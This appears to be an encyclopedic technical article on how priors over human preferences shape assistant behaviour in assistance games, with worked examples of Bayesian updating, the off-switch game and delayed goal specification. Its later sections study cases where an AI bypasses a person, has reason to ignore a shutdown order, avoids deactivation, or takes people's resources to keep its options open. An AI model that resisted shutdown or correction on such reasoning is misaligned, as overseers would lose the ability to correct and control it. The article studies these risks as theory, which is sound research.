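# Priors over human preferences in assistance games

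## Assistance games and the role of the prior

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one agent helping another without fully knowing what the other wants. The two players, a person and an AI assistant, receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. The assistant starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what the person might want, and has to infer the person's preferences from what the person does. The prior affects everything the assistant does afterwards, but how to choose it is one of the less developed parts of the theory.

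Researchers proposed assistance games as an alternative to giving machines a fixed objective. Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly outside the laboratory, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective will resist interference. A machine that is unsure of the objective has a reason to keep watching the person and, in a related model called the off-switch game, to let the person switch it off.

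### The formal definition

Most later work uses some version of the definition that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave under the name CIRL. A game consists of:

- a set of states $s$, each a description of the world at one moment;
- a set of actions $a^H$ for the person and a set of actions $a^R$ for the assistant;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted;
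- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters $\theta$;
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which turns a state, a pair of actions and a value of $\theta$ into a number;
- an initial distribution $P_0(s, \theta)$, which contains the prior over $\theta$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Play begins with a random draw from $P_0$ of a starting state and a value of $\theta$, which stays fixed throughout the game. The person sees $\theta$ and the assistant does not, but both know $P_0$. At each step, both players see the state, act, receive the same reward, and see each other's action. In some versions, the players take turns. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) studies a version in which the person moves first and the assistant replies.

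The parameter $\theta$ can stand for anything that determines the reward, such as the dish a person is cooking, the relative value of two products, or a set of tests that a program should pass.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy $\pi^H$ can depend on $\theta$. The assistant's policy $\pi^R$ can depend only on what it has observed. The two players together try to maximise the expected return:

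$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, which is the value of $R$ for that step's state and pair of actions under the true $\theta$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance events in the world, randomness in the policies, and the draw of $\theta$. If there are finitely many possible preferences, the objective can be written as $J = \sum_\theta P_0(\theta)\, J_\theta$, where $J_\theta$ is the expected return when the person has preferences $\theta$. Each possible $\theta$ is therefore weighted by its prior probability.

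### Updating on what the person does

When the assistant sees the person act, it revises its belief by Bayes' rule. If $b(\theta)$ is its current belief, then after it observes action $a^H$ in state $s$ the new belief is

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta')}$$

The term $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ is the likelihood, the probability that a person with preferences $\theta$ would take action $a^H$ in state $s$. The assistant cannot look this probability up, so it needs a human model, an assumption about how preferences turn into behaviour. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), groups the set of possible preferences, the prior over them and the human model into a "population model". The grouping makes sense because inference requires all three.

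The usual human model is Boltzmann rationality. Let $Q(s, a; \theta)$ be the total reward that a person with preferences $\theta$ can expect from taking action $a$ now and acting well afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses $a$ with probability

$$\pi^H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta))}$$

so better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes do occur. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect optimality. One argument for the formula, which *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) sets out, starts from a person who achieves some satisfactory level of expected reward. Among all the ways of choosing that reach this level, the Boltzmann rule is the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it builds in no further assumption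 about the person. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human choice when developers infer rewards from people's comparisons.

In an example update with invented numbers, a person in a kitchen wants either tea or coffee, and the assistant's prior probability for coffee is 0.8, based on past experience. The person can reach for the kettle or the coffee grinder. The kettle is worth 2 to a tea drinker and 0 to a coffee drinker, while the grinder is worth 0 to a tea drinker and 1 to a coffee drinker. The gap is smaller for the coffee drinker because coffee needs hot water too. With $\beta = 1$, a tea drinker reaches for the kettle with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ and a coffee drinker with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. The person reaches for the kettle.

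| Goal | Prior | Probability of reaching for the kettle | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tea | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.45 |
| Coffee | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.215 | 0.55 |

The action was more than three times as likely from a tea drinker, but the assistant still considers coffee more probable. If it had started from even odds, the same action would have raised its probability for tea to 0.77. The posterior also depends on the human model. With the original prior and $\beta = 3$, which represents a more reliable person, the probability for tea would be 0.84.

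In the kitchen, a second or third action would probably correct the mistake, but some tasks end too soon for that. Lazarski and Fisac describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks, with two blocks already stacked and one left for each of them to place. For the shape the person wants, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. For the other shape, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. If the person is perfectly rational and puts a block at the side, the likelihood of that move is 1 under the true goal and ½ under the false one, so a robot that gave the true goal prior probability $b$ now gives it $2b/(1+b)$. This is still less than one half when $b$ is below one third. Lazarski and Fisac conclude that a robot with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape will complete the wrong shape whatever the person does. This robot assumes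 that the person acts as if alone. They propose a robot that expects the person to choose moves partly to communicate, which changes the robot's model of the person but not its prior.

### Why the best assistant is best only relative to its prior

AI researchers usually model planning problems as Markov decision processes, in which a decision-maker sees the state, acts, collects a reward and moves to a new state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden. The decision-maker gets clues about that part and keeps a probability distribution over it, called a belief state.

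An assistance game becomes a POMDP if the person's policy is fixed. The person is then part of the environment, and their actions provide evidence about $\theta$. The world is the visible part of the state, and $\theta$ is the hidden part, which stays constant. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) built their model on this observation in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, with a user's goal as the hidden component. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that the two problems are equivalent: if the person's policy does not change, the assistant can find its own best policy by solving a POMDP in which it is the only agent.

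Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a related theorem for the harder case in which the person's policy can also be chosen. They imagined a coordinator who instructs both players in advance, and showed that the coordinator faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of a world state and a value of $\theta$. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about $\theta$.

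Neither result makes the problem easy. Fern and colleagues showed that planning for the assistant is PSPACE-complete even when actions have fully predictable effects, which in practice rules out exact solutions for large problems. In the coordinator's version, the coordinator must also tell the person what to do under every possible $\theta$, so four actions and ten goals give $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible instructions at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant.

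A policy in an assistance game is optimal relative to the prior, which serves as the POMDP's initial distribution over its hidden state. Suppose the kitchen assistant's prior assigns probability 0.8 to the person wanting coffee and 0.2 to tea, and the assistant has to start a drink before the person has moved. If the right drink earns a reward of +1 and the wrong one −1, starting coffee has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Coffee is therefore the optimal action, and a tea drinker gets the wrong drink. Better planning would not help the tea drinker, because the plan is already the best one for that prior.

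Relying on the prior is harmless in the mathematics, where the prior is by definition the true distribution from which $\theta$ is drawn. In a real deployment there is no such known distribution, so a designer has to write down a prior, and the proof of optimality applies only to the extent that this prior is correct. Russell includes the same condition in his summary of the theory, where he writes that an assistant that solves the game has non-negative value to people "under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its prior. The support is the set of reward parameters to which the prior gives more than zero probability.

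### Learning a reward first and optimising it afterwards

The more common approach separates learning a reward function from acting on it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and a planner can then maximise it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, usually fits a reward model to people's judgements of outputs and then trains the system to score well on that model.

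Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the separated approach as a special case of their game, with a learning phase followed by a phase in which the assistant acts alone. In their example, a person wants some mix of paperclips and staples, and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the relative value of paperclips. The assistant starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$. The person can make only two items and makes two staples, which under the assumed human model means that $\theta$ is below ⅓. The assistant's belief is now uniform between 0 and ⅓, with a mean of ⅙. It can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Since it will get no more evidence, its best policy is to act as though $\theta$ were ⅙. It makes 90 staples, because their expected reward is 75, compared with 50 for the even split.

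Replacing a distribution with its average is correct there only because learning has stopped. Russell makes the general point that one can average out uncertainty about the objective when nothing will ever resolve it, but not when further evidence may arrive. In the kitchen example, the probability that the person wants coffee is 0.55 after they reach for the kettle. Starting coffee has an average reward of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so an assistant using only the average would start it. But if the person's next action would settle the question and the delay reduces the reward by 0.2, waiting is worth 0.8. The solution to an assistance game takes into account this comparison between acting now and waiting. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF leaves it out, because training for highly rated single responses discourages a system from asking clarifying questions or hedging.

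Keeping both players in one game also changes what the person does. In the paperclip example, a person with $\theta = 0.49$ who ignored the assistant would make two staples, which are worth slightly more. In the optimal solution, this person makes one paperclip and one staple, giving up a little reward now so that the assistant gets a better estimate of $\theta$.

### Where the framework came from, and what small games concealed

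Fern and colleagues wanted a general basis for software that helps people with everyday tasks. Their model, a hidden-goal Markov decision process, treated the user as part of the environment. Two years later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a full player, so their solutions can include the person teaching the machine. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) then presented the idea to a general audience as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The second principle requires a prior but does not specify which one. More recently, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the same two players repeat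 many times.

For most of this history the prior received little attention, largely because the experiments were small. In one test by Fern and colleagues, twelve graduate students cooked in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes, and the better version of the assistant saved them about 64 per cent of their actions. The designers listed the goals in advance and used what they call an "uninformative prior" over them. This is good enough for eight recipes, because if each action rules out half of the remaining candidates, three actions identify the dish, and a poor starting guess does little harm. Fern and colleagues remark that a user's first few actions often reveal the goal. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the small-scale games that followed had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

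In the same 2014 work, the choice of prior did have a measurable effect in a test on computer folders, where the assistant had to guess which of 226 folders a user was heading for. An earlier system considered only folders the user had opened before, and their ancestors. Fern and colleagues mixed that system's predictions with a uniform distribution over all the folders, and gave the predictions more weight as the user returned more often to familiar ones. With a simulated user, the gains were modest: the wider prior alone cut the average number of clicks from 1.37 to 1.32, and revising the recommendations after each user action brought it down to 1.23.

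Laidlaw and colleagues later built an assistant for a Minecraft construction game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Narrowing that set to a single goal by repeated halving would take about 1,330 steps, compared with three in the kitchen example. No designer can list all the candidates, and a prior that weighted every arrangement of blocks equally would put nearly all its probability on structures nobody would want to build. Someone therefore has to give the assistant an initial idea of what people tend to want. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell suggested fitting the prior to data when a product serves a large population, and making the set of possible preferences as broad as possible when the aim is to study worst cases. He added that much of the analysis of assistance games lacked a more rigorous way of developing priors.

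## How a very broad prior blocks useful action

A designer who does not know what people want might, out of caution, give the assistant a prior that makes every possible preference about equally likely, so that nobody is ruled out. But the assistant chooses actions by their expected reward, and under such a prior all actions may have about the same expected reward.

### Acting on the average reward

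As in the paperclip example, an assistant that will learn nothing more about $\theta$ can replace its belief with an average. Its policy leads to the same states, with the same probabilities, under every $\theta$, and only the rewards differ. If the assistant acts alone, its expected return is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^R}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t; \theta)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^R}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar{R}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

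where $\bar{R}(s, a) = \sum_\theta P_0(\theta)\, R(s, a; \theta)$ is the prior's average reward function. The two sides are equal because expectations are linear. The best policy is therefore the one that would suit a person whose preferences were exactly $\bar{R}$, even if no such person exists. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe this as well known, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves a version by adapting a result that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007.

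Now suppose the prior is symmetric across outcomes, so that swapping any two outcomes leaves it unchanged. Every outcome then has the same average reward, and every policy has the same expected return. The person may still strongly prefer some outcomes to others, but the rankings under different values of $\theta$ cancel when the assistant averages over them.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied an assistance game in which the person reveals the whole reward function at some random later time, and the assistant learns nothing before then. They show that as the expected wait grows without limit, the assistant cannot do better than maximise the average reward $\bar{R}$. In the same model, if the prior draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, every state has an average reward of ½. Until the person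 reveals the reward function, policies can differ only in how well they preserve the assistant's ability to pursue whatever goal it later learns. If all states are equal in that respect too, every policy is optimal until then.

An almost symmetric prior is not much better, because the assistant will maximise whatever small differences remain in the average, even if the designer introduced them by accident.

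### What the assistant does when no action stands out

A flat average can lead to four kinds of behaviour, depending on what else the assistant can do.

An assistant is indifferent when every option, including doing nothing, has the same expected reward. For example, a robot might have to arrange a bookshelf with a prior under which every arrangement, including the current one, is equally likely to be the right one. If moving books carries no penalty, the robot has no reason to prefer moving a book to leaving it. Any behaviour is then optimal, so what the robot does depends on how its software breaks ties.

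If acting has a negative average reward and doing nothing is worth zero, the assistant does nothing. A cautious designer often wants this outcome, but it requires the prior to assume that inaction is harmless under every $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that he ran into this problem while programming a robot to plan cautiously by comparing plans under the least favourable of several inferred reward functions. Adding a constant to a reward function does not change how a person with that reward behaves, so his inference method left the constants arbitrary, and they dominated the comparison. He fixed this by choosing a reference point on which all the reward functions agreed. That choice also determined what the robot did when it was very uncertain, which he said the designer has to specify.

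When the person is available, the assistant can also defer to their decision by waiting, asking or allowing shutdown. Deferring is worthwhile only if the assistant expects the benefit of the person's decision to outweigh the time and attention it takes.

Sometimes an assistant has no safe default and no time to ask. A car in fast traffic, for example, cannot safely just stop. Hadfield-Menell gave the self-driving car as a case where waiting for the person can be worse than acting on a best guess, because someone who has just turned their attention back to the road may drive badly at first. Designers of real cars know a good deal about what passengers want, so the car's best guess is a good one. A car with a flat prior would have to choose a manoeuvre by whatever rule its software uses to break ties, which could get someone killed.

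### An example with n goals

Suppose a person has exactly one of $n$ goals, all equally likely. The assistant gets +1 for serving the right goal, −1 for serving a wrong one and 0 for doing nothing. It can also ask yes/no questions, which the person answers truthfully, but each question lowers its score by 0.1.

If the assistant guesses, it is right with probability $1/n$, so its expected reward is

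$$\frac{1}{n} - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{2}{n} - 1$$

If the assistant asks questions before acting, each one can rule out half of the remaining goals, so it needs about $\log_2 n$ questions to find the right one among $n$. Each question reduces its reward by 0.1, so it ends up with a reward of about $1 - 0.1\log_2 n$.

| Number of goals | Guess at once | Find out, then act | Best choice |
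| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | Find out |
| 8 | −0.75 | 0.70 | Find out |
| 64 | −0.97 | 0.40 | Find out |
| 1,024 | −1.00 | 0 | Find out or do nothing |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | −0.99 | Do nothing |

With more than 1,024 goals, the assistant does nothing. No other way of asking would be better, because identifying one of $n$ equally likely goals takes at least $\log_2 n$ yes/no answers on average. Stopping early doesn't help either, because a guess between the last two candidates is worth 0 on average and the questions have already reduced the assistant's reward.

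The limit depends heavily on $c$, the reward lost per question. The assistant gives up beyond $2^{1/c}$ goals, so halving $c$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the limit from about a thousand goals to about a million. At $c = 0.1$, finding the right goal among ten, about as many as in the early experiments, is worth about two-thirds of the full reward. For the $10^{400}$ goals in the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, asking questions that each halve the remaining goals would be worthwhile only if $c$ were less than about 0.00075.

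If the prior keeps all the goals but puts 96 per cent on one of them and spreads the rest over the others, serving the most probable goal at once gives an expected reward of 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92, whether the other 4 per cent covers three goals or $10^{400}$. The assistant acts without asking, because knowing the goal for certain would raise its expected reward by only 0.08, from 0.92 to 1, and asking one question reduces the reward by 0.1. If the 4 per cent were spread evenly over $10^{400}$ goals, identifying the exact goal would still take more than 50 questions on average, but the assistant has no reason to ask them.

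The next example returns to equal probabilities over more than 1,024 goals and adds one action worth 0.3 under every goal, such as clearing the worktop in a kitchen. The assistant takes this action at once, even though it still has no idea what the person ultimately wants, because 0.3 is more than it can get by guessing, asking or doing nothing. With any number of goals above 128, it would prefer this action to finding out the person's goal.

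The assistant therefore gets stuck because the possible goals have different best actions, not because there are many of them. A prior can cover an enormous number of reward functions without difficulty if most of its probability lies on ones with the same best action, or if some useful first step is good under all of them. Two goals are enough to cause trouble if they require opposite actions and the assistant cannot reach the person.

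The relevant quantity is the value of information, the gain in expected reward from learning something before acting. If the assistant could learn $\theta$ exactly, the gain would be

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_a R(a; \theta)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[R(a; \theta)\right]$$

The value of learning the person's goal is 1 when the many goals are equally likely, 0.08 when one has 96 per cent of the probability, and 0.7 when a safe action is available. An assistant with a very broad prior can get stuck because the information it needs has a high value, but the loss from obtaining it is even higher.

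Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a robot that makes this comparison. The robot keeps a distribution over possible tasks and estimates how much its choice would improve if the person compared a given pair of actions. It asks about the best pair only if the expected improvement exceeds a set threshold. In a simulation of motorway driving, the tasks differed in the preferred lane, speed and following distance. This robot scored higher and asked fewer questions than one that asked whenever it was very unsure of the value of its best action. The result fits the argument that uncertainty is worth resolving only when it affects the decision. However, the two robots also chose their questions differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of deciding when to ask.

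The robot values each question as if it were the last, which makes the calculation manageable but can make it underestimate how much asking would help when its prior is broad. In the example with $n$ equally likely goals, the best single question is "Is it this one?", which gets a yes with probability $1/n$ and is therefore worth $1/n - 0.1$. An assistant that looked only one question ahead would give up when there were more than ten goals, instead of more than 1,024. Myers and Sadigh's team acknowledge this short-sightedness, but argue that another approximation in their method errs toward optimism and may offset it.

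### The off-switch game

The value of information also explains when a machine will let a person switch it off. In the off-switch game, a robot is considering one action, which is worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, which yields $U$;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

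A rational person allows the action if $U$ is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting yields whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. Compared with the better of the robot's other two options, the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The robot's expected gain from waiting can never be negative, because $\max(U, 0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan does better by waiting, provided that waiting is free and the person is rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. They also point out that, for waiting to help, the person's decision has to depend on $U$. A robot that treats the person as a source of random interruptions,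 like lightning, has nothing to gain by waiting.

Suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. With a mean of 1 and a cost of 0.5 for the person's attention, the results are:

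| Standard deviation | Gain from deferring | Gain minus cost | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.42 | Act |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.10 | Act |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.26 | Defer |
| 10 | 3.51 | 3.01 | Defer |

The action is worth 1 on average in every row, and only the robot's uncertainty changes. Once the standard deviation passes about 2.3, the robot asks the person instead of acting. The same uncertainty that makes it defer also makes it withhold help. At a standard deviation of 1, the person gets the benefit without doing anything, but at 3 they have to evaluate a proposal first, and they get nothing if they are asleep or busy.

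A designer could therefore try to make a robot easier to switch off by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this. In their model, the value of the robot's action varied across customers, and each customer gave the robot a noisy signal of that value. Making the robot treat the signal as less reliable than it was strengthened its incentive to wait, but past a certain point made it less useful. The robot's value was highest when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

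The basic game gives the robot an action to propose, but in practice the robot has to find one, so the number of possible actions matters. If there are a thousand, only one is good and the robot's prior does not favour any, the person will reject its first proposal 999 times out of 1,000. Hadfield-Menell similarly told AXRP that a larger set of possible reward functions means the person has to provide more information before the system is useful. He added that thinking about what one wants unavoidably takes effort, so an optimal assistant would not try to learn a person's preferences completely.

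### Human error, costly feedback and repeated rounds

The guarantee that deferring never hurts depends on several assumptions, which later researchers relaxed. According to Garber, Subramani and colleagues in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examined the assumptions that the game lasts one round and that human feedback is free, and Carey (2018) dropped the assumption that the person and the machine have exactly the same payoffs.

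Human error was already part of the original analysis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a Boltzmann-rational person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. For a normal belief, the gain from deferring becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrides what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's approval responds strongly to how good the action is. The second is what the overrides would cost if they were random. A confident robot facing an unreliable person will therefore bypass them, and sometimes it should. The authors' example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

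In a simpler model of error, the person gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, however much is at stake. If asking is free and the robot's belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the robot stops deferring once the error rate exceeds about 7 per cent. If the standard deviation is 3 instead, it keeps deferring up to about 30 per cent. A less certain robot defers to a less reliable supervisor because its own guess is worse. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, on the grounds that the normal distribution and the Boltzmann model are usually unrealistic, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

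A cost for feedback changes the result even if the person never makes mistakes. In the table, an attention cost of 0.5 was enough to make the robot act without asking when the standard deviation was 1. If it asked before each of a hundred such actions, it would use 50 units of the person's attention and gain about 8. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the cost of the machine's request from the cost of the person's review. If the machine asks and the person trusts it without reviewing the proposal, they lose the cost of asking and gain nothing. They benefit only if the person reviews the proposal and makes a correction worth more than both costs together.

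In repeated games, a broad prior can also give a robot a reason to resist shutdown. In a one-round game, the robot loses nothing by shutting down once it learns that its proposal was bad. Now suppose the game has 100 rounds, and the person orders a shutdown after the first proposal. The robot has another possible action, and its belief about that action's value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it stayed on and proposed this action, it could expect about 0.40 per round, because it would carry on only with the person's approval. That comes to about 39 over the remaining 99 rounds, while shutting down yields 0. The robot has learned only that its first proposal was bad, so it has a reason to ignore the order. With a standard deviation of 3, staying on is worth about 118. A broader belief thus gives the robot more reason to stay on, as well as more reason to ask before acting.

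A third possible reply largely removes this conflict. If the person can tell the robot to drop the proposal but stay on, a rational person will order a shutdown only when none of the robot's options is worth trying, so the robot has no reason to resist. But if the person makes mistakes, the robot may still suspect that the order is one of them.

A machine can be willing to ask for reasons other than its prior over preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a machine that chooses at each step between acting and asking. Its model includes the off-switch game as the special case in which the person always reviews a request and can only permit the action or shut the machine down. The machine in this model defers because of the rewards it has learned, not because it starts out uncertain about what the person wants.

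### When the assistant knows things the person does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant and the robot knows less. Garber and colleagues studied what happens when each side has some private information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files, and an assistant writes code to do it. The person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, while only the assistant knows whether the code is meant for the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The payoffs from running it are:

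| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person cannot tell which code it has written. Their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. In the best joint strategy, then, the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person because it has seen that it wrote legacy code, which can do little harm on either system.

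A broad prior over preferences is therefore not enough to guarantee deference, even with free feedback and a rational person. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it has no relevant information that the person lacks. If the person has nothing to add to what the assistant has observed, the assistant never needs to defer. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because only the person has private information.

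Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) has an example with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other. This raises the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it still asked every time. By asking about only one type, the assistant lets the person know which type it has, and the person can then block the one combination that would do serious damage.

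Letting the assistant explain itself solves the problem only if it can convey everything it has observed, in which case always deferring is optimal again. When it can convey less, a single extra message can take it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Garber and colleagues prove this by constructing example games, but leave open how often it happens in practice.

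## What an assistant can still do when it knows little about the goal

Clearing the worktop was a good move in the kitchen example because it was worth 0.3 under every goal. Many tasks have useful first steps like this, which is the main reason an assistant with a very broad prior can still help. Some researchers have the assistant protect its own ability to serve whatever goal it learns later. Others have it increase the person's ability to act. A third group drops the prior and looks for guarantees that hold without one.

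### Preparing for a goal that arrives later

Turner and colleagues describe a delayed specification game, in which the person announces the reward function at a random time $t$. They compare the waiting assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who can stay near several likely customers, and to an empty restaurant that gets ready for a range of orders.

After the announcement, the assistant simply follows an optimal policy for the announced reward function. The main theorem concerns its policy before that. On a scale normalised by the discount factor, the expected return is

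$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}(s_t)\right]$$

The sum is the average reward under the prior, $\bar{R}$, that the assistant collects while it waits. $\mathrm{POWER}(s)$ is the normalised return, averaged over the prior, that the assistant would get from state $s$ onward if it learned the reward function at $s$ and then acted optimally. The best early policy balances these two quantities.

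If the announcement has the same probability $p$ of arriving at every step, the problem is much easier to solve. The assistant can then treat the waiting period as an ordinary Markov decision process with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$, in which each state's reward is $1-p$ times its average reward plus $p$ times its average optimal value.

Suppose there are $n$ equally likely goals, and serving the right one earns 1 per step. The assistant can commit permanently to one goal now, or wait, earn nothing, and serve the right goal once the person announces it. Committing earns $1/n$ per step on average. With discount factor $\gamma$, waiting is better if the expected wait is shorter than $\gamma(n-1)/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 890 steps for ten goals and about 99 million for a million goals.

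A broader prior therefore strengthens the case for staying flexible. In the earlier example with yes/no questions, the assistant gave up when there were more than 1,024 possible goals because each answer carried a penalty. Here the person is assumed to reveal the entire reward function without any penalty, so the assistant doesn't need an informative prior.

Unless $\gamma = 0$, every early policy is equally good only if all states have the same POWER and the same average reward. If $\gamma = 0$, every early policy is equally good because only the present state counts and the assistant cannot change it. In real environments, POWER is seldom the same in every state, since an assistant can nearly always break something or get stuck, so even a flat prior usually gives it a reason to be careful.

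Turner and colleagues tested this kind of caution in two small grid worlds. One agent pursued only a visible goal. The other also received a penalty whenever an action, compared with doing nothing, changed its ability to earn reward under any of 20 randomly generated reward functions. In one world, the direct route to the goal pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, and in the other it risked bumping into a pacing person. The researchers revealed the true reward function halfway through each 20-step episode.

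The cautious agent scored higher on 78 per cent of 1,000 random reward functions in the crate world, but on only 49 per cent in the other world. The researchers could not explain the difference. When the true reward was to reach the goal without the side effect, the cautious agent led by 472 and 495 points. When they reversed the sign of that reward function, it trailed by only 2 and 20 points.

Randomly chosen goals were thus enough to protect the goal a designer would probably want. But the agent needed a visible goal to do anything useful, and the random goals only stopped it from doing damage. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the prior is hard to specify in practice. They think existing methods for limiting side effects are reasonably insensitive to the choice of prior, but have not proved this.

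### The danger of keeping options open

In a delayed specification game, the assistant cannot affect when the announcement arrives, but a real assistant might be able to delay or block it. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent might prevent people from correcting it in order to pursue its present objective, or might move out of their reach.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more general reason for concern by proving that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one permanent outcome, while staying on lets a machine choose among three others, and each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of the three is worth 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for shutdown, and staying on is optimal for three-quarters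 of the reward functions. With 99 alternatives, staying on is optimal for 99 per cent.

This counts possible reward functions, which is different from predicting what goal a trained system will have. Turner and colleagues caution that treating a reward function as the goal an agent ends up with can be misleading. An assistant that knows its goal will come from the person also has a reason to remain correctable, because it would not learn the goal if it blocked the person from announcing it.

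The choice of prior still matters. If the prior treats all states alike, states in which people have lost control of their resources are no worse on average than others, so the assistant may take those resources to keep its own options open. The penalty in the grid-world experiments offers some protection against this, because it applies to gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses.

### Increasing the person's influence

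An assistant could instead try to keep the person's options open by maximising their empowerment, a measure of how strongly their actions affect what happens later. Du (2023), in *Human-Centric Reward Design*, gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer the goal mistakenly picks B. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person cannot fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

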